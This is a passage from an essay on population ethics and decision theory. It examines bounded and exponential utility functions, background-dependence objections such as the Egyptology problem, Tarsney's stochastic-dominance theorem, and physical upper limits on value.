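The drawback is that it never becomes less cautious. Suppose the agent faces the original choice a thousand times, with a separate coin toss each time. With c = 10^10, it takes the certain lives every time, for a total of 10^13. If it gambled every time, it would get 1.5×10^13 on average, with a chance of less than one in 10^24 of ending up with fewer than 10^13. It would refuse the gambles even if someone offered all thousand as a package.

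The exponential function also has no floor. If bad lives count as negative, the utility of 10c bad lives is about −22,000, and each further c bad lives multiplies the distance from the ceiling by 2.7. A mugger who threatens to create bad lives therefore has more power over this agent than over one whose utility is proportional to the number of lives. An agent whose utility has both a ceiling and a floor can't have an exponential function throughout, so some of its choices must depend on the background.

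A floor on utility can cause trouble too. In one example from the forum discussion, you get a day of happiness if a coin lands heads, but everyone is tortured for a trillion days if it lands tails. If that much torture is close to the floor, you would agree to make it last forever in return for a second happy day on heads. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of limits on badness, since further years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad.

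### When the background differs between worlds

The factor exp(−m/c) cancels only if it is the same in every world the agent considers possible. Suppose world S has no background lives and world L has 10c. The factor is 1 for S and exp(−10) for L, so the same change counts about 0.005% as much in L as in S when the agent makes a choice.

If the two worlds are equally likely and c is 10^10, an agent choosing between adding 1,000 lives in S (option A) and adding a million in L (option B) chooses A, because B's million lives count as only about 45. The agent chooses as if L were 22,000 times less likely than it believes. This partial rescaling happens without any change to the utility function.

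Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians have good evidence that life was just as good in the past, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that an earlier generation falsified the records to hide a terrible history. The people of this utopia can help everyone alive, or help a few people in a way that works only if the conspiracy theory is true. Suppose the official history contains 40c good lives and the conspiracy theory leaves a total worth roughly zero. Even if the theory has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, helping one person in that case outweighs helping 200 billion people if the official history is true. The ceiling therefore makes an improbable world dominate the agent's choices, which is what a ceiling is supposed to prevent.

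### The Egyptology objection

Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit raised a similar problem for average utilitarianism in the 1980s. On that view, whether having a child makes the world better can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their lives are part of the average. Wilkinson discusses the corresponding objection to theories on which an agent shouldn't pursue tiny chances of enormous value in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2024). It seems absurd that an agent should need to study Egyptology, or count the inhabitants of a galaxy it can't affect, before deciding whom to help.

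An exponential function answers the objection only when the agent knows the background, or when the background is unrelated to what its options achieve. Beckstead and Thomas give a recipe for cases in which it is related, which we can apply with c = 10^10. Suppose there is a 10% chance that another galaxy will contain 2.8×10^11 lives, whatever the agent does. Option 1 adds 2.8×10^23 lives here if that happens. Option 2 adds 2.8×10^11 lives, but only in a different case, which has a probability of one in ten trillion.

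Option 1 adds a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability. But its expected utility is only 0.1 × exp(−28), or about 7×10^−14, because the other galaxy is full whenever option 1 works. Option 2 has an expected utility of 10^−13, so the agent chooses it. If the other galaxy were certain to be empty, option 1 would be a trillion times as good as option 2. Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid theory must accept some case of this kind, whether or not it uses expected utility.

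The agent could ignore whatever it can't affect and judge each option by the difference it makes. To do this, it has to subtract the background lives before applying its utility function. An existing rule, which the forum questioner had hoped would do this, compares options by the expected difference in their utilities. It applies the utility function first and subtracts afterwards, so with bounded utilities it always leads to the same choices as ordinary expected utility. Subtracting the lives first does stop the Egyptians from affecting the choice. However, if a thousand agents in separate galaxies each faced the original choice and judged only their own differences, they would all take the certain lives, and the total would almost certainly be lower than if they had all gambled.

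Another reply in the forum discussion is that the bound could be very large, such as 10^100 times the welfare of the whole civilisation of ancient Egypt. Then nothing in Egypt would noticeably affect a choice made today. But this requires an enormous c, which makes an agent nearly as vulnerable to long shots as one with no ceiling.

A stronger reply is that theories without a ceiling also violate the principle behind the objection. Wilkinson sets out an argument by Jeffrey Russell that uses one coin toss and the St Petersburg game. Prospect H lets you play the game if the coin lands heads and gives you nothing if it lands tails, and prospect T does the reverse. The two are equally good. Suppose that a distant galaxy will contain exactly as much value as H pays out.

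| Total value | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if you choose H | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Probability if you choose T | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

The pattern continues to the right. T is now better, because it replaces a one-half chance of 0 with a one-half chance of 2. The background, which the agent can't affect, has broken a tie, and the only assumption about preferences was stochastic dominance. Anyone who accepts that assumption and takes St Petersburg games seriously must accept that the background sometimes matters.

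Wilkinson concludes that the principle should cover only backgrounds that are statistically independent of the options. This restriction seems right, since what happened in Egypt is usually no evidence about whether a present-day project will succeed. It also excludes the case of the full galaxy, where the background and the success of option 1 were correlated.

### Uncertainty about everything else

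A theorem by Christian Tarsney makes even the restricted principle a serious problem for ceilings. If an agent is uncertain enough about the value of the rest of the world, a gamble can stochastically dominate a safe option that it doesn't dominate when the two are compared alone.

Suppose the choice is again between 10^10 lives for certain and an even chance of 3×10^10, and the total elsewhere (good lives minus bad ones) follows a Laplace distribution centred on 0. This distribution has a sharp peak and thicker tails than a bell curve. The total is typically about 10^11 from 0.

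| Chance that the overall total exceeds | If the agent takes the certain lives | If it gambles |
|---|---|---|
| −5×10^10 | 72.6% | 73.6% |
| 0 | 54.8% | 56.5% |
| 5×10^10 | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| 10^11 | 20.3% | 21.6% |

The gamble gives a better chance of exceeding any given level, not only these four. So any agent whose utility has a ceiling and a floor and who always prefers more lives to fewer should gamble, however low the ceiling is. For this choice, the typical distance has to be at least 2.08×10^10.

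Wilkinson uses this to argue against ceilings. The gamble is better with the background, and an independent background shouldn't matter, so the gamble is better without it too. The same reasoning favors almost any gamble with a higher expected number of lives, including a tiny chance of a vast number. An agent with an exponential utility function can resist this argument, but only because the function has no floor and a background this uncertain has a thick lower tail, so every option has an expected utility of minus infinity.

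Wilkinson considers several justifications for the claim that an independent background shouldn't matter, and finds that some of them lead back to contradictions. The most promising one is that, once we learn what the background is, we face the same two options as before, with the same amount added to every outcome. But for an agent with utility n/(n + c), adding the same amount to every outcome can change which option is better. So Wilkinson's argument shows what such an agent has to give up, more than it shows that the agent is confused.

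Tarsney's theorem doesn't need the principle. It implies that an agent that really is this uncertain must gamble now, but may take the certain lives if it ever becomes sure about the background. The uncertainty has to be large in proportion to the odds. If the total number of lives elsewhere follows a Laplace distribution, the agent must give up one certain life for a one-in-10^30 chance of a vast number only if that total is typically about 10^30 lives or more from the distribution's centre. So background uncertainty can require an agent to take gambles at moderate odds that a utility ceiling would reject, while still allowing it to refuse the mugger.

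### A ceiling set by physics

The agent may not have to choose a ceiling if the value it can affect is already limited. *What is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) argues that the value our decisions can affect is finite unless our understanding of physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. Nothing travels faster than light, so our descendants can reach only the Milky Way in the next 100,000 years. Economic growth of 2% a year over that period would multiply the world's output by 10^860. Turning the galaxy's entire mass into human beings would make about 4×10^40 people. Even if each one produced 10^100 dollars' worth of value a year, growth over the period would average only about 0.3% a year.

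Their more general argument is that a region of limited size and mass can hold only limited information, so it can be in only finitely many distinguishable states. They put the number at 2 to the power of 10^134 for the galaxy over this period. An agent that compares finitely many states must have a best one and a worst one, so its utilities are bounded whatever the shape of its utility function.

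This kind of ceiling doesn't require extra lives to count for less. Utility can be proportional to lives up to 4×10^40, the most there can be. The agent accepts every physically possible upgrade of the raffle machine, and it can decide without knowing anything about Egypt. A physical limit may make expected utilities finite, but it does little to stop the agent from taking long shots. The agent gives up ten billion lives for a 10^−30 chance of filling the galaxy, since that chance is worth 4×10^10 lives on average.

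Sandberg and Manheim admit that they can't rule out a future discovery that allows infinite value. They doubt it will happen, because new theories have more often added limits than removed them. Relativity, for instance, permits fewer kinds of motion than Newton's mechanics did. That is a good reason to give larger worlds a low probability, but a low probability isn't enough for an agent whose utility function has no ceiling of its own. If the agent gives even a one-in-a-billion chance to physics that allows worlds of every size, its expected utility may again fail to exist.

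They also set aside the parts of the universe that we can never reach, because we can't affect what happens there. An agent whose utility is proportional to the number of lives can do the same. But if an agent's utility is n/(n + c), whether it should gamble with the lives it can affect can depend on how many people live in those unreachable places.
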